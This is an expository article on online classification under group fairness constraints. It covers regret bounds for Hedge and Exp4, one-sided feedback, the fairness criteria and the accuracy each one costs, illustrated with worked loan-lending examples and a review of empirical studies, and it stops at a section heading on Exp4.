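# Regret guarantees for online classification under group fairness, and what fairness costs in generalisation error

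## Sequential decisions, protected groups and regret

Online classification means assigning cases to classes one at a time, as they arrive, while learning from earlier results. A lender, for example, grants or refuses each loan application before the next one comes in. It knows little at first about who repays, and improves as results accumulate. Group fairness requires its decisions to treat groups of people, such as women and men, alike in some measurable respect. Regret is how much more such a lender loses while learning than it would have lost by following a good lending rule from the start.

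### Groups, contexts and policies

Each applicant belongs to one of M groups, defined by a protected characteristic such as sex or ethnicity. The context is everything else the lender knows about the applicant, such as income and credit history, and there are N possible contexts. The lender chooses among K actions, and in this example K = 2 (grant or refuse). Each action a has a loss ℓ(a) between 0 and 1. Here the loss is 1 for a mistake (lending to someone who defaults, or refusing someone who would have repaid) and 0 otherwise.

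A policy π is a rule that gives, for each group g and context x, a probability π(g, x, a) for each action a. Pasteris, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024), in *Fairness with Exponential Weights*, use the word for any classifier that may randomise. Randomising matters for fairness because it can combine unfair rules into one that treats groups equally. Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues (2020), in *Equal Opportunity in Online Classification with Partial Feedback*, give the example of a rule that accepts every woman and rejects every man, and a second rule that does the reverse. Each is as unfair as a rule can be, but a lender who picks between them by a fair coin toss for each applicant treats both groups identically. The resulting decisions are not very useful, however, because they ignore everything else about the applicant.

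### The online and batch protocols

The online problem runs for T trials. On trial t:

1. The lender settles on a policy πₜ.
2. An applicant arrives, with group gₜ and context xₜ.
3. The lender draws an action aₜ according to the probabilities πₜ(gₜ, xₜ, ·).
4. The lender suffers the loss ℓₜ(aₜ) and receives some feedback about the losses.

The learner chooses a policy before seeing the applicant because a single decision about one person cannot be equal or unequal between groups. Group fairness depends on how the policy would treat everyone who might apply.

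In the batch problem the lender instead receives n past cases all at once, each with its group, context and losses, and produces one policy from them. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, stresses that this policy then stays as it is and takes no new information into account. Its quality is its generalisation error, the expected loss on a new case from the distribution p that produced the training cases:

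E₍g,x,ℓ₎~p [ Σₐ π(g, x, a) ℓ(a) ].

Batch learning therefore needs to assume that past and future applicants are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), which online learning can do without. Blum, Gunasekar and colleagues (2018), in *On preserving non-discrimination when combining expert advice*, doubt that loan data are i.i.d. Repayment varies with the state of the economy, and a loan granted today can change whether the borrower, or people around the borrower, will be able to repay later. Online learning can instead assume nothing about how the cases arise and prove guarantees for every possible sequence. Theorists describe this as play against an adversary who chooses the sequence, though the applicants themselves need not be hostile. An oblivious adversary fixes the whole sequence in advance, while an adaptive one may react to what has happened so far.

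### What the lender gets to see

Under full-information feedback, the learner sees the loss of every action after each trial. An investor, for example, can see the prices of all stocks, including those they did not buy. Under bandit feedback, the learner sees only the loss of the action it chose. A doctor, for example, sees how a patient responds to the treatment given but never learns how the same patient would have responded to another.

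Lenders usually get less information than either full-information or bandit feedback would provide. If they grant a loan, they find out whether the applicant repays, but if they refuse, they don't find out whether the applicant would have repaid. This is called one-sided feedback, or apple tasting, after the problem of sorting apples when the only way to tell whether one is rotten is to bite it. With two actions and a loss of 0 or 1, bandit feedback amounts to full information, because a learner that sees the loss of its own action can work out the loss of the other. Under one-sided feedback, the learner can't do this after a refusal because it doesn't see its own loss.

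*Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) shows how many extra mistakes a lender can make when it doesn't find out whether refused applicants would have repaid. Suppose there is an unlimited number of applicant types and exactly one type repays, but the lender does not know which. With full information, the lender needs to make only one mistake, because it can refuse everyone until a refused applicant turns out to be a repayer, and from then on grant loans to that type. With one-sided feedback, the lender learns nothing from refusals, so it has to make some losing loans to find the type that repays, and the unavoidable number of mistakes grows like √T. If instead exactly one type defaults, one mistake is again enough, because the lender learns from the loans it grants. Raman and colleagues also prove that when no rule fits the data perfectly, the best achievable regret is still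 of order √T, up to a logarithmic factor. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026) studies a variant in which the learner chooses the order of the cases.

### Four criteria of group fairness

Statistical parity, also called demographic parity, holds if the policy chooses each action at the same overall rate in every group. Let μ(g, x) be the share of group g that has context x. This μ is the target population, the distribution with respect to which the policy must be fair. The criterion is then

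Σₓ μ(g, x) π(g, x, a) = Σₓ μ(g′, x) π(g′, x, a) for all groups g, g′ and all actions a.

A group-blind policy, which does not use group membership, can easily fail demographic parity. Suppose 70% of group A and 40% of group B have high incomes, and the lender grants loans to high earners with probability 0.8 and to low earners with probability 0.2. Group A then receives loans at a rate of 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62, and group B at a rate of 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.44. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, argue that ignoring the protected characteristic does not work because other features stand in for it.

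The remaining criteria take the true outcome y into account. Hardt and colleagues introduced two of them. Equal opportunity, in their version, requires that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan whatever their group, which is the same as equal false negative rates:

P(refuse | g, repay) = P(refuse | g′, repay).

Bechavod and colleagues use the name for equality of either one of the two error rates. Equalized odds requires both, so it adds equal false positive rates:

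P(grant | g, default) = P(grant | g′, default).

Equalized error rates, which Blum and colleagues proposed, requires only that the average loss be the same, whichever kind of mistake causes it:

E[ℓ(a) | g] = E[ℓ(a) | g′].

With a loss of 0 or 1 this is equality of accuracy, the name in *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML* (2018).

The following invented figures, for 100 applicants in each group, show how the criteria come apart.

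| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, granted | 48 | 32 |
| Would repay, refused | 12 | 8 |
| Would default, granted | 2 | 6 |
| Would default, refused | 38 | 54 |

| Criterion | What must be equal | Group A | Group B | Satisfied? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Share of applicants granted a loan | 50/100 = 0.50 | 38/100 = 0.38 | No |
| Equal opportunity | Share of repayers refused | 12/60 = 0.20 | 8/40 = 0.20 | Yes |
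| Equalized odds | Share of repayers refused, and share of defaulters granted | 0.20 and 2/40 = 0.05 | 0.20 and 6/60 = 0.10 | No |
| Equalized error rates | Share of mistakes | 14/100 = 0.14 | 14/100 = 0.14 | Yes |

Satisfying one fairness criterion can violate another. If two more of group A's defaulters had received loans, the false positive rates would both be 0.10 and equalized odds would hold, but group A would have 16 mistakes and group B 14. If the lender had instead granted 12 more loans in group B, to the 8 refused repayers and 4 more defaulters, both groups' approval rates would be 0.50 and statistical parity would hold. But equal opportunity would fail, because the lender would refuse no repayers in group B and still refuse a fifth of them in group A.

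A lender who predicted every outcome correctly would satisfy every criterion in the table except statistical parity, because 60 people in group A would repay and only 40 in group B. Hardt and colleagues criticise statistical parity for this reason, and because a lender can satisfy it by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as it approves the same percentage of each group. These objections do not establish which criterion is right for a given use, and Bechavod and colleagues explicitly decline to say that equal opportunity is always the right one.

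Two further choices affect how strong a guarantee is. First, a constraint may allow a small difference between groups, called the slack. With a slack of 0.05, the false positive rates in the table would satisfy the constraint. Second, a criterion may apply to the policy on every trial, measured over a population, or only to the average over the whole history of decisions. Pasteris et al. and Bechavod et al. impose it on every trial, while Blum et al. impose it on the average over the history.

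### Regret

Take any fixed policy π* as the comparator. The learner's regret against it is its expected total loss minus the total expected loss that π* would have had on the same applicants:

R(π*) = E[ Σₜ ℓₜ(aₜ) ] − Σₜ Σₐ π*(gₜ, xₜ, a) ℓₜ(a),

where the expectation is over the learner's own random draws. Without further conditions the comparator may be any policy in some class, usually the one that turns out best in hindsight. Under a fairness requirement the comparator has to be fair as well.

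If regret grows more slowly than T (sublinearly), the regret per trial, R/T, shrinks towards zero. Suppose the lender's regret is 150 mistakes after 10,000 applicants, or 1.5 per hundred. If regret grows like √T, it will be 1,500 after a million applicants, or 0.15 per hundred, and the lender's error rate will be approaching the comparator's. If it grows in proportion to T, it will be 15,000, and the lender will still be making 1.5 extra mistakes per hundred. Theorists therefore treat sublinear regret as the mark of learning. But regret only measures performance relative to the comparator, so a lender with no regret against a comparator that errs on 40% of applicants also errs on about 40%.

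### Hedge

The basic algorithm for full-information feedback is Hedge, also known as multiplicative weights. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) traces it to Littlestone and Warmuth in 1994 and Freund and Schapire in 1997. It works with a finite set H of experts. An expert e is a fixed rule that recommends an action e(x) for each context x, and |H| is the number of experts. Hedge gives every expert a weight, initially 1. On each trial it picks an expert with probability proportional to its weight and follows that expert's recommendation. It then sees all the losses and updates every weight:

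wₜ₊₁(e) = wₜ(e) · exp(−η ℓₜ(e(xₜ))).

The number η > 0 is the learning rate. With η = ln 2 ≈ 0.69, a loss of 1 halves an expert's weight and a loss of 0 leaves it unchanged. Suppose the lender has three experts: "grant everyone", "refuse everyone" and "grant to high earners only". The table lists their figures in that order.

| Trial | Applicant | Probabilities | Losses | Hedge's expected loss | New weights |
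|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High income, repays | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0, 1, 0 | 0.33 | 1, 1/2, 1 |
| 2 | Low income, defaults | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.40 | 1/2, 1/2, 1 |
| 3 | Low income, repays | 0.25, 0.25, 0.5 | 0, 1, 1 | 0.75 | 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 |

Hedge's total expected loss is about 1.48. The best experts, "grant everyone" and "grant to high earners only", each lost 1, so the regret is 0.48.

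The general bound follows from watching the total weight W, which in the example falls from 3 to 2.5, 2 and 1.25. Seldin gives the proof in a few lines. W falls quickly whenever Hedge does badly: on each trial it shrinks at least by the factor exp(−ηm + η²s/2), where m is Hedge's expected loss on that trial and s is the expected square of that loss. But W can never fall below the weight of the best single expert, which is exp(−ηL) if that expert's total loss is L. W starts at |H|. Putting the two facts together and taking logarithms gives

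regret ≤ ln|H| / η + (η/2) · (sum of s over all trials).

Losses are at most 1, so the last sum is at most T. A small η makes the first term large, because Hedge is slow to abandon bad experts, and a large η makes the other term large, because Hedge overreacts to single results. The best balance is η = √(2 ln|H| / T), and the bound becomes

regret ≤ √(2T ln|H|).

For three experts and 10,000 applicants this is about 148 mistakes. The number of experts enters the bound only through its logarithm, so the lender can use a great many. With 20 contexts and two actions there are 2²⁰ deterministic rules, slightly more than a million, and the bound against the best of them is still only about 527. Listing a million experts would be slow, but Pasteris and colleagues point out that Hedge's update has the same form as Bayes' rule, so any efficient method of Bayesian inference over the same rules can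 do the computation. The initial weights then act as a prior and need not be equal. If they sum to 1 and expert e starts with weight ϑ(e), then ln(1/ϑ(e)) replaces ln|H| in the bound against e.

A more careful analysis halves this bound. *Modifying Squint for Prediction with Expert Advice in a Changing Environment* (2022) reports that η = √(8 ln|H| / T) gives a bound of √((T/2) ln|H|). Little further improvement is possible. If every expert's losses are tosses of a fair coin, any algorithm has an expected loss of T/2, while the luckiest of the |H| experts loses about √((T/2) ln|H|) less when T and |H| are large. These choices of η require knowing T in advance, but a rate that falls over time does not. *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime* (2018) gives ηₜ = 2√(ln|H| / t), with regret at most √(T ln|H|) for every T at once.

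### Exp4 and the price of seeing one loss

Hedge cannot run on bandit feedback, because its update needs the loss of every expert's recommendation. Consider a lender that chooses among K = 4 interest rates and sees only how the rate it offered turned out. Exp4, which Auer and colleagues published in 2002, fills the gap with estimates. Let pₜ(a) be the probability that the algorithm chooses action a, which is the combined share of weight of the experts that recommend a. After the trial, Exp4 sets

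estimated loss of a = ℓₜ(a) / pₜ(a) if a was the chosen action, and 0 otherwise,

and feeds these estimates to Hedge as if they were the real losses.

Dividing the observed loss by the action's probability corrects for how rarely the learner observes that loss. If the lender offers a certain rate with probability 0.1 and that rate's loss is 1, the estimate is 10 one time in ten and 0 otherwise, so it averages 1, the true value. The same holds for every action with nonzero probability.

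The estimates are right on average but noisy, and the noise is where K comes in. In the bound for Hedge, the square of the loss appeared in the sum of s, which was at most 1 per trial. Now the estimates take the place of the losses. The expected square of the estimate for action a is pₜ(a) · (ℓₜ(a)/pₜ(a))² = ℓₜ(a)²/pₜ(a), which is huge for an unlikely action. But s averages over the actions with the weights pₜ(a), and these cancel the denominators. What remains is the sum of ℓₜ(a)² over the K actions, which is at most K. The term ηT/2 therefore becomes ηKT/2, the best learning rate is √(2 ln|H| / (KT)), and the bound is

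regret ≤ √(2KT ln|H|).

So bandit feedback costs a factor of √K. With four interest rates the guaranteed regret is twice what it would be with full information.

A better algorithm could not avoid most of this. Chase, Ito and Mehalel (2025), in *A Tight Lower Bound for Non-stochastic Multi-armed Bandits with Expert Advice*, proved that the smallest achievable regret is of order √(KT ln(|H|/K)) when there are at least as many experts as actions and T is large enough, which matches Kale's 2014 upper bound. In their proof, they hide one slightly better expert, right with probability 1/2 + ε, in one of about K/2 batches of experts, where each batch recommends only its own two actions. Trying an action from one batch gives no information about the others, so the learner has to test the batches separately. Each test takes on the order of ln(|H|/K)/ε² trials. If ε is small enough, the T trials run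 out before the learner finds the right batch, and it loses about ε per trial throughout. Exp4's bound has ln|H| in place of ln(|H|/K), which makes little difference unless there are few experts.

The lender with one-sided feedback can also use Exp4 if the losses are redefined as 0 for a loan that is repaid, 1 for a loan that defaults, and 1/2 for every refusal. The lender then always knows the loss, even after refusing. Under the original losses, granting a loan is better than refusing by 1 for an applicant who would repay, and worse by 1 for one who would default. The new losses halve both differences and keep their direction, so the true regret is exactly twice the regret in the new losses. Bechavod and colleagues state the general result that such a transformation turns a bandit algorithm with regret R(T) into a one-sided one with regret at most 2R(T). For Exp4 with two actions, this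 gives a bound of 4√(T ln|H|). For the lender with 20 contexts and 10,000 applicants, the bound is about 1,490 extra mistakes, compared with 527 if refused applicants' outcomes were visible.

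## The fair comparator, and the accuracy it gives up even with unlimited data

The fair comparator is a fixed policy that satisfies the fairness constraint, and a fair learner's regret is its loss minus that policy's loss. The constraint may rule out the most accurate policies, so even a lender who knew everything about the population might make more mistakes under the constraint than without it.

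### The two parts of a fair learner's loss

Suppose applicants arrive independently from a fixed distribution. Let L* be the error rate of the best policy without any constraint, and L_fair the error rate of the best policy that satisfies the constraint. After T applicants, the learner's expected loss above the unconstrained optimum is

learner's loss − T·L* = T·(L_fair − L*) + (learner's loss − T·L_fair).

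The difference L_fair − L* is the population price of fairness. The last bracket is the regret against the best fair comparator.

For example, suppose the lender's data predict repayment perfectly. Half of the applicants belong to group 1, where 60% would repay, and half to group 0, where 20% would. Without a constraint the lender makes no mistakes, and approves 60% of group 1 and 20% of group 0. Statistical parity requires the same approval rate q in both groups. If q lies between 0.2 and 0.6, the lender has to refuse some repayers in group 1 (a fraction 0.6 − q of the group) and lend to some defaulters in group 0 (a fraction q − 0.2). Its error rate is

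½(0.6 − q) + ½(q − 0.2) = 0.2,

whichever q it chooses. Values of q outside this range cost more, so the population price of parity is 0.2.

A regret bound does not measure the accuracy that the fair comparator gives up. A learner with a regret of 150 after 10,000 applicants makes 2,150 mistakes, and 2,000 of them come from the constraint. The regret would still be 150 if parity added no mistakes. For instance, Pasteris and colleagues prove a bound that holds against every policy with exact parity, but it has no term for the number of mistakes such a policy makes.

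### Strict and loose comparators

A stricter constraint on the comparator lets fewer policies qualify, and the best of them may be less accurate. If the constraint has slack d, the lender in the example needs to close only 0.4 − d of the gap between the two approval rates, and the accuracy it gives up falls to (0.4 − d)/2, which is 0.15 when d is 0.1.

Pasteris and colleagues allow the target population to change from trial to trial. Their comparator must then be fair with respect to every population that occurs, which can be a stricter requirement than exact parity in one population. In the extreme case, only policies that ignore the context qualify. In the example, the best such policy refuses everyone and is wrong about the 40% of applicants who would repay.

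The next table compares one learner with four comparators. The learner, whose own constraint has a slack of 0.1, misclassifies 16% of 10,000 applicants.

| Comparator | Comparator's error rate | Learner's regret |
|---|---|---|
| Best policy that ignores the context | 0.40 | −2,400 |
| Best policy with exact parity | 0.20 | −400 |
| Best policy with slack 0.1 | 0.15 | 100 |
| Best policy without a constraint | 0 | 1,600 |

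The regret against exact parity is negative because the learner approves group 1 more often than group 0, which the comparator may not do. This avoids more mistakes than learning adds. Learners that have to estimate the population often have this advantage, because they need some slack in the constraint. Negative regret is therefore a sign of good learning only if the learner and the comparator obey the same constraint.

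Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024), in *Minimax Optimal Fair Classification with Bounded Demographic Disparity*, correct for this by charging the learner for its extra unfairness. When the constraint forces the best policy to change, their measure is

(learner's error rate − comparator's error rate) + λ·(learner's gap − comparator's slack),

where λ is the error that a unit of gap saves. In the example λ is ½, so the learner's score against exact parity is (0.16 − 0.20) + ½ × 0.1 = 0.01. This amounts to 100 mistakes in 10,000, the same as its regret against the comparator with slack 0.1.

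### The best policy under statistical parity

Real data do not predict repayment perfectly. Let ρ(g, x) be the chance that an applicant from group g with context x would repay, and let p₁ and p₀ be the groups' shares of all applicants. Granting the loan is a mistake with probability 1 − ρ, and refusing it is a mistake with probability ρ. Granting instead of refusing therefore changes the expected error by 1 − 2ρ, so a lender without a fairness constraint should grant whenever ρ is above ½.

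Suppose this gives group 1 the higher approval rate. To reduce the gap, the lender can attach a charge λ to it and minimise

error rate + λ · (approval rate in group 1 − approval rate in group 0).

Consider the applicants in group 1 with context x. They make up a fraction μ(1, x) of their group and p₁μ(1, x) of all applicants. Granting them loans changes the error rate by p₁μ(1, x)(1 − 2ρ) and the gap by μ(1, x). It is worthwhile if p₁(1 − 2ρ) + λ is negative. In group 0 an approval narrows the gap, so λ has the opposite sign. Solving for ρ gives the two rules:

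- in group 1, grant if ρ(1, x) > ½ + λ/(2p₁);
- in group 0, grant if ρ(0, x) > ½ − λ/(2p₀).

Zeng and colleagues show that the best policy has this form, with a random choice, where necessary, for applicants exactly at a threshold. The gap shrinks as λ rises, so the lender raises λ from zero until the gap is no larger than the slack. If the gap is already small enough at zero, λ stays there and fairness does not reduce accuracy. A lender with a finite data set has to estimate the thresholds, which can add further error.

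*Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Group Fairness* (2022) points out that how far each threshold shifts depends on the size of the group. Changing one decision affects a small group's approval rate more than a large group's, so the small group's threshold moves further. λ never needs to exceed the smaller group's share. If group 0 is the smaller one, its threshold is 0 when λ equals that share, which is low enough to approve everyone in the group.

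Suppose the groups are equally large and that ρ is spread evenly between 0.2 and 1 in group 1, and between 0 and 0.8 in group 0. On average, 60% of group 1 and 40% of group 0 would repay. With both thresholds at ½, the lender approves 62.5% of group 1 and 37.5% of group 0, and errs on 28.75% of applicants. At λ = 0.1 the thresholds are 0.6 and 0.4, and the lender approves half of each group. Closing the 25-point gap in approval rates raises the error rate by 1.25 percentage points, to 30%.

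Parity lowers accuracy this little because the lender changes its decisions only for people whose chance of repaying is close to 50%. With a slack of 0.05, λ is 0.08 and the loss falls from 1.25 points to 0.8, because the lender no longer has to make the changes that reduce accuracy most.

With perfect prediction, ρ is always 0 or 1. In the first example, which has equal groups, moving the thresholds therefore changes no decisions until λ reaches ½. The thresholds are then 1 and 0, and every changed decision is a full mistake, which is why the exchange rate was ½.

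If group 1 instead makes up 90% of applicants and group 0 only 10%, still with perfect prediction and repayment rates of 60% and 20%, λ stops at 0.1. The threshold is then 0 in group 0 and about 0.56 in group 1. The lender's decisions for the majority don't change, but it lends to half of the minority's defaulters, which raises the minority's approval rate from 20% to 60%. These mistakes affect 40% of the minority but only 4% of all applicants, so overall accuracy falls by 0.04. If the minority had the higher repayment rate, accuracy would fall by the same amount, but the mistakes would be refusals of two thirds of the minority's repayers. A small overall loss of accuracy can therefore coincide with a high error rate in the smaller group.

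### More groups and more classes

With perfect prediction and M groups, let p_g be the share of group g and b_g its base rate, the proportion who would repay. If the lender approves every group at rate q, its error rate is

Σ_g p_g |b_g − q|.

The best q is the weighted median of the base rates, meaning that at most half of all applicants belong to groups with a lower base rate and at most half to groups with a higher one. Take four groups with shares 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 and base rates 0.6, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The weighted median is 0.5, and the loss in accuracy is 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.11. Adding groups does not by itself increase this loss, which is at most half the difference between the highest and lowest base rates.

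This sum is a special case of a result in *Fair and Optimal Classification via Post-Processing* (Xian, Yin and Zhao, 2022), which covers any number of groups and classes and allows for imperfect prediction. The paper treats the task as a transport problem. For any given proportions of people to receive each class, the lender distributes each group over the classes in those proportions with as few expected mistakes as possible. The lender then chooses the proportions that make the total number of expected mistakes smallest.

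Their analysis also shows when parity can be achieved without losing accuracy. With perfect prediction, this requires equal base rates. With imperfect prediction, equal base rates are not enough. Suppose 60% of each of two equally large groups would repay. In one group the lender can tell exactly who would, and in the other every applicant looks the same, with ρ = 0.6. To maximise accuracy, the lender approves 60% of the first group and all of the second. The way to restore parity with the least loss of accuracy is to refuse 40% of the second group. Each refusal raises the chance of a mistake from 0.4 to 0.6, so the overall error rate rises by ½ × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.04. Parity does not reduce accuracy if the class probabilities have the same distribution in every group, since the same decision rule is then best for all of them.

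With several classes, such as four credit grades, an adjusted score for each class replaces the threshold. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification*, derive the best policy for a lender that may not use the applicant's group. Under statistical parity it picks the class i with the highest value of

P(class i | x) + Σ_g λ(i, g) · (1 − P(group g | x)/p_g).

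The bracket is negative if people with features x belong to group g more often than applicants in general do. A positive λ(i, g) therefore lowers the score of class i for these people, and a negative one raises it. If the features carry no information about the group, all the brackets are zero and the lender picks the most likely class. Parity then does not raise a group-blind lender's error rate, even where it would raise a group-aware lender's. But under parity, the group-blind lender's error rate can never be lower than the group-aware lender's, because a group-aware lender can always ignore the group.

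### What the other criteria cost

Perfect predictions satisfy equal opportunity, equalized odds and equalized error rates, so requiring them does not reduce accuracy in the example with base rates of 0.6 and 0.2.

When prediction is imperfect, equal opportunity usually lowers accuracy too. The derivation is the same as for parity, except that λ now applies to the gap between the two groups' approval rates for repayers. The thresholds become 1/(2 − λ/(p₁b₁)) in group 1 and 1/(2 + λ/(p₀b₀)) in group 0, the form given in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (Sharma, Koç and colleagues, 2026). *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* (2024) extends such group-specific thresholds to equalized odds.

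In the example where ρ is evenly spread, the unconstrained lender refuses 22% of the repayers in group 1 and 39% of those in group 0. Thresholds of about 0.56 for group 1 and 0.43 for group 0 bring both figures to 29% and raise the error rate by about 0.6 percentage points. The two groups' error rates are already equal without a constraint, so requiring them to be equal adds no error. The table compares the error each constraint adds here with the error it would add if prediction were perfect and the groups had the same base rates of 0.6 and 0.4.

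| Criterion | Price with imperfect prediction | Price with perfect prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Equalized error rates | 0 | 0 |
| Equal opportunity | 0.006 | 0 |
| Statistical parity | 0.0125 | 0.10 |

Combining criteria can cost more than either alone. Under equalized odds, the gap in approval rates equals the gap in base rates multiplied by the difference between the true and false positive rates. A lender can therefore narrow the approval gap only by making its decisions less informative. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) turns this into a lower bound:

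error rate ≥ min(p, 1 − p) · (1 − approval gap / base-rate gap),

where p is the overall proportion of repayers. With base rates of 0.6 and 0.2 in equal groups, p is 0.4. A lender that satisfies both equalized odds and exact parity must err on at least 40% of applicants, which is no better than refusing everyone. Parity alone costs 20% and equalized odds alone costs nothing.

### The objection that the labels are biased

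All these losses in accuracy are calculated on the assumption that the labels are correct. Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, argue that if the labels are biased against a group, a fairness constraint can make a classifier more accurate. One of their examples is a system that learns to score job applications from a biased hiring manager's past scores.

In their model, the best rule for each group accepts the same proportion of people, and the true outcome differs from the rule's prediction with the same probability ε for everyone. The training data are accurate for the advantaged group. For the disadvantaged group, which makes up a share r of the population, a positive case stays in the data with probability β₊ and a negative case with probability β₋. Each remaining positive case then receives a negative label with probability ν. Blum and Stangl prove that, with unlimited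 data, the most accurate rule that satisfies equal opportunity on the biased data is the best rule for the true outcomes, provided that

(1 − r)(1 − 2ε) + r[(1 − ε)β₊(1 − 2ν) − εβ₋] > 0 and

(1 − r)(1 − 2ε) + r[(1 − ε)β₋ − εβ₊(1 − 2ν)] > 0.

The first condition keeps the learner from rejecting everyone, and the second keeps it from accepting everyone. Both conditions hold at any level of bias if the disadvantaged group makes up at most a third of the population and ε is below ¼.

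Suppose, for example, that the disadvantaged group makes up a quarter of all loan applicants. In both groups, the best rule accepts half of the applicants, and 90% of those it accepts would repay, as would 10% of those it refuses. Now suppose the records wrongly list 60% of the disadvantaged group's repayers as defaulters. Even among those the best rule would accept in that group, only 0.9 × 0.4 = 36% appear to repay, so a learner without a fairness constraint refuses the whole group. It is wrong about half of that group and 20% of all applicants.

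Equal opportunity prevents this. The false labels affect repayers regardless of their context, so the best rule still accepts 90% of the recorded repayers in each group and satisfies the constraint. A learner that refused everyone in the disadvantaged group would also have to refuse everyone in the other group, where the labels are accurate, so the mistakes would be counted. The learner therefore finds the best rule, and the true error rate falls from 20% to 10%.

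A lender that checked both policies against its own records would find an error rate of 12.5% without the constraint and 16% with it. The lender would conclude that the constraint had reduced accuracy by 3.5 points, when it had in fact raised accuracy by 10.

The choice of constraint matters here. If positive cases are missing from the data, the best rule accepts a smaller proportion of the disadvantaged group's recorded cases than of the other group's, so statistical parity can rule it out. If repayers carry false labels, some of the people the best rule rightly accepts count as false positives, so equalized odds rules it out even when prediction is otherwise perfect. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma and Deshpande, 2023) shows that the result for equal opportunity also holds when ε varies from person to person, as long as ε stays below a bound under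 ½ and the true base rates are equal.

The objection is strong when the accuracy lost to fairness is measured on labels there is reason to distrust, but it does not show that fairness never reduces accuracy. Blum and Stangl assume equal base rates and equally accurate rules in the two groups, so the best rule already satisfies equal opportunity for the true outcomes, and requiring it loses no true accuracy. They concede that equal base rates may be unrealistic in some settings, though they point to alleged crimes that groups commit at similar rates but are arrested for at very different rates. If 60% of one group and 20% of another really would repay, parity would still reduce accuracy after the labels were corrected.

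### Trade-offs measured in practice

*Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* (Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani, 2020) studied four programmes that could help only a limited number of cases. One, in a Kansas county, could offer mental health outreach to 500 people at risk of returning to jail. The other three chose apartment buildings in San José for safety inspections, students in El Salvador at risk of dropping out, and school projects in the United States at risk of missing their funding goals. The fairness criterion was equal opportunity, measured by recall, the proportion of cases in need that the programme selects.

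Before correction, recall was between 50% and 250% higher in the favoured group. The researchers then set a separate threshold for each group on past data and tested the result on later data. The disparities shrank substantially, while precision, the proportion of selected cases that needed help, changed by less than one percentage point in every programme.

These results show that equal opportunity can be achieved with almost no loss of accuracy, but they provide little evidence about statistical parity. Rodolfa and colleagues suggest that their settings may be favourable because a programme that can help only a few people selects those with high scores. Near that threshold, every group has many people in need, so a small shift in the thresholds can equalise recall. They expect larger losses where resources are less scarce, or where predictions are much less accurate for some groups than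 for others.

Studies of parity report a wider range. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026), the constraint reduced accuracy by at most 3.5 points on COMPAS, a data set about reoffending, and on the census data in Folktables. On medical expenditure data it reduced accuracy by between 7 and 13 points. *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework* (2025) found a trade-off on all four of its data sets. Accuracy was fairly stable under mild constraints and fell visibly under strict ones. Zeng and colleagues' method shows the same pattern on Adult, a set of census records. Tightening the slack from 0.14 to 0.12 reduced accuracy by 0.1 points, and tightening it from 0.02 to zero reduced it by 0.3. The total reduction from 0.14 to zero was 1.7 points. The threshold rules predict this pattern, since the changes that lose the least accuracy come first.

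The accuracy that fairness gives up even with unlimited data depends only on the population and the features, but a measured loss of accuracy also depends on the algorithm. On one data set in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, three models all closed about 96% of the gap in approval rates, but one lost 15.9 points of accuracy, another 14.8 and the third 1.0. The population alone cannot explain differences this large. A model may also lose little accuracy because it was inaccurate to begin with.

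Sharma and colleagues therefore estimate the loss of accuracy directly. Their method needs only each person's group and an estimate of ρ. It uses part of the data to set the thresholds for a given λ and the rest to measure the error rate and the gap, then searches over λ to trace the whole curve. In their experiments, several established fairness algorithms made more mistakes than the estimated optimum even when the constraint imposed no restriction, so some of the accuracy loss that people attribute to fairness has other causes. However, errors in ρ or biased labels would distort the estimate.

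*Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (2026) notes that researchers have improved accuracy and fairness together by collecting more data or by correcting for bias in the data they had. A fairness constraint can still reduce accuracy in such cases, because better features change both the best fair policy and the best unconstrained one. In the example with base rates of 0.6 and 0.4, moving from imperfect to perfect prediction cuts the error rate under exact parity from 30% to 10%. But the accuracy lost to parity rises from 1.25 percentage points to 10, because a lender without the constraint would now make no mistakes.

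## Exact statistical parity on every trial when the population is known

A lender that knows the target population can achieve exact statistical parity on every trial, with a regret bound of the same order as if it learned about each group separately and ignored fairness. *Fairness with Exponential Weights* (Pasteris and colleagues) proves this with an algorithm called FEW, which runs one copy of Hedge for each group. Before each decision, FEW corrects the resulting policy so that it takes each action at the same rate in every group. Afterwards it penalises the experts for the unfairness it had to correct, which moves later policies towards parity.

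An earlier version of this work, *Fair Exploration and Exploitation* (Pasteris, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2024), covered only contexts with no known structure. The February 2025 version introduced FEW, which works with any set of experts, and appeared at NeurIPS as *Statistical Parity with Exponential Weights* (2025).

### The game

The learner follows the online protocol with bandit feedback against an oblivious adversary, who also fixes a target population μₜ for each trial. The learner sees μₜ at the start of the trial and must then choose a policy with exact parity with respect to μₜ. As before, the comparator must be fair with respect to every population in the sequence.

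The applicants do not have to come from μₜ. If most of group B's applicants in one month have low incomes, group B's approval rate may be lower than group A's that month. Parity means that the two expected rates would be equal if each group's applicants came from the target population. *Fair Exploration and Exploitation* uses the example of stop-and-search, where police officers decide whom to search. The contexts are people or clusters of people, the groups are ethnicities, and parity with respect to the true population means that officers search the same proportion of each ethnicity.

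### Why adding the constraint to Exp4 is impractical

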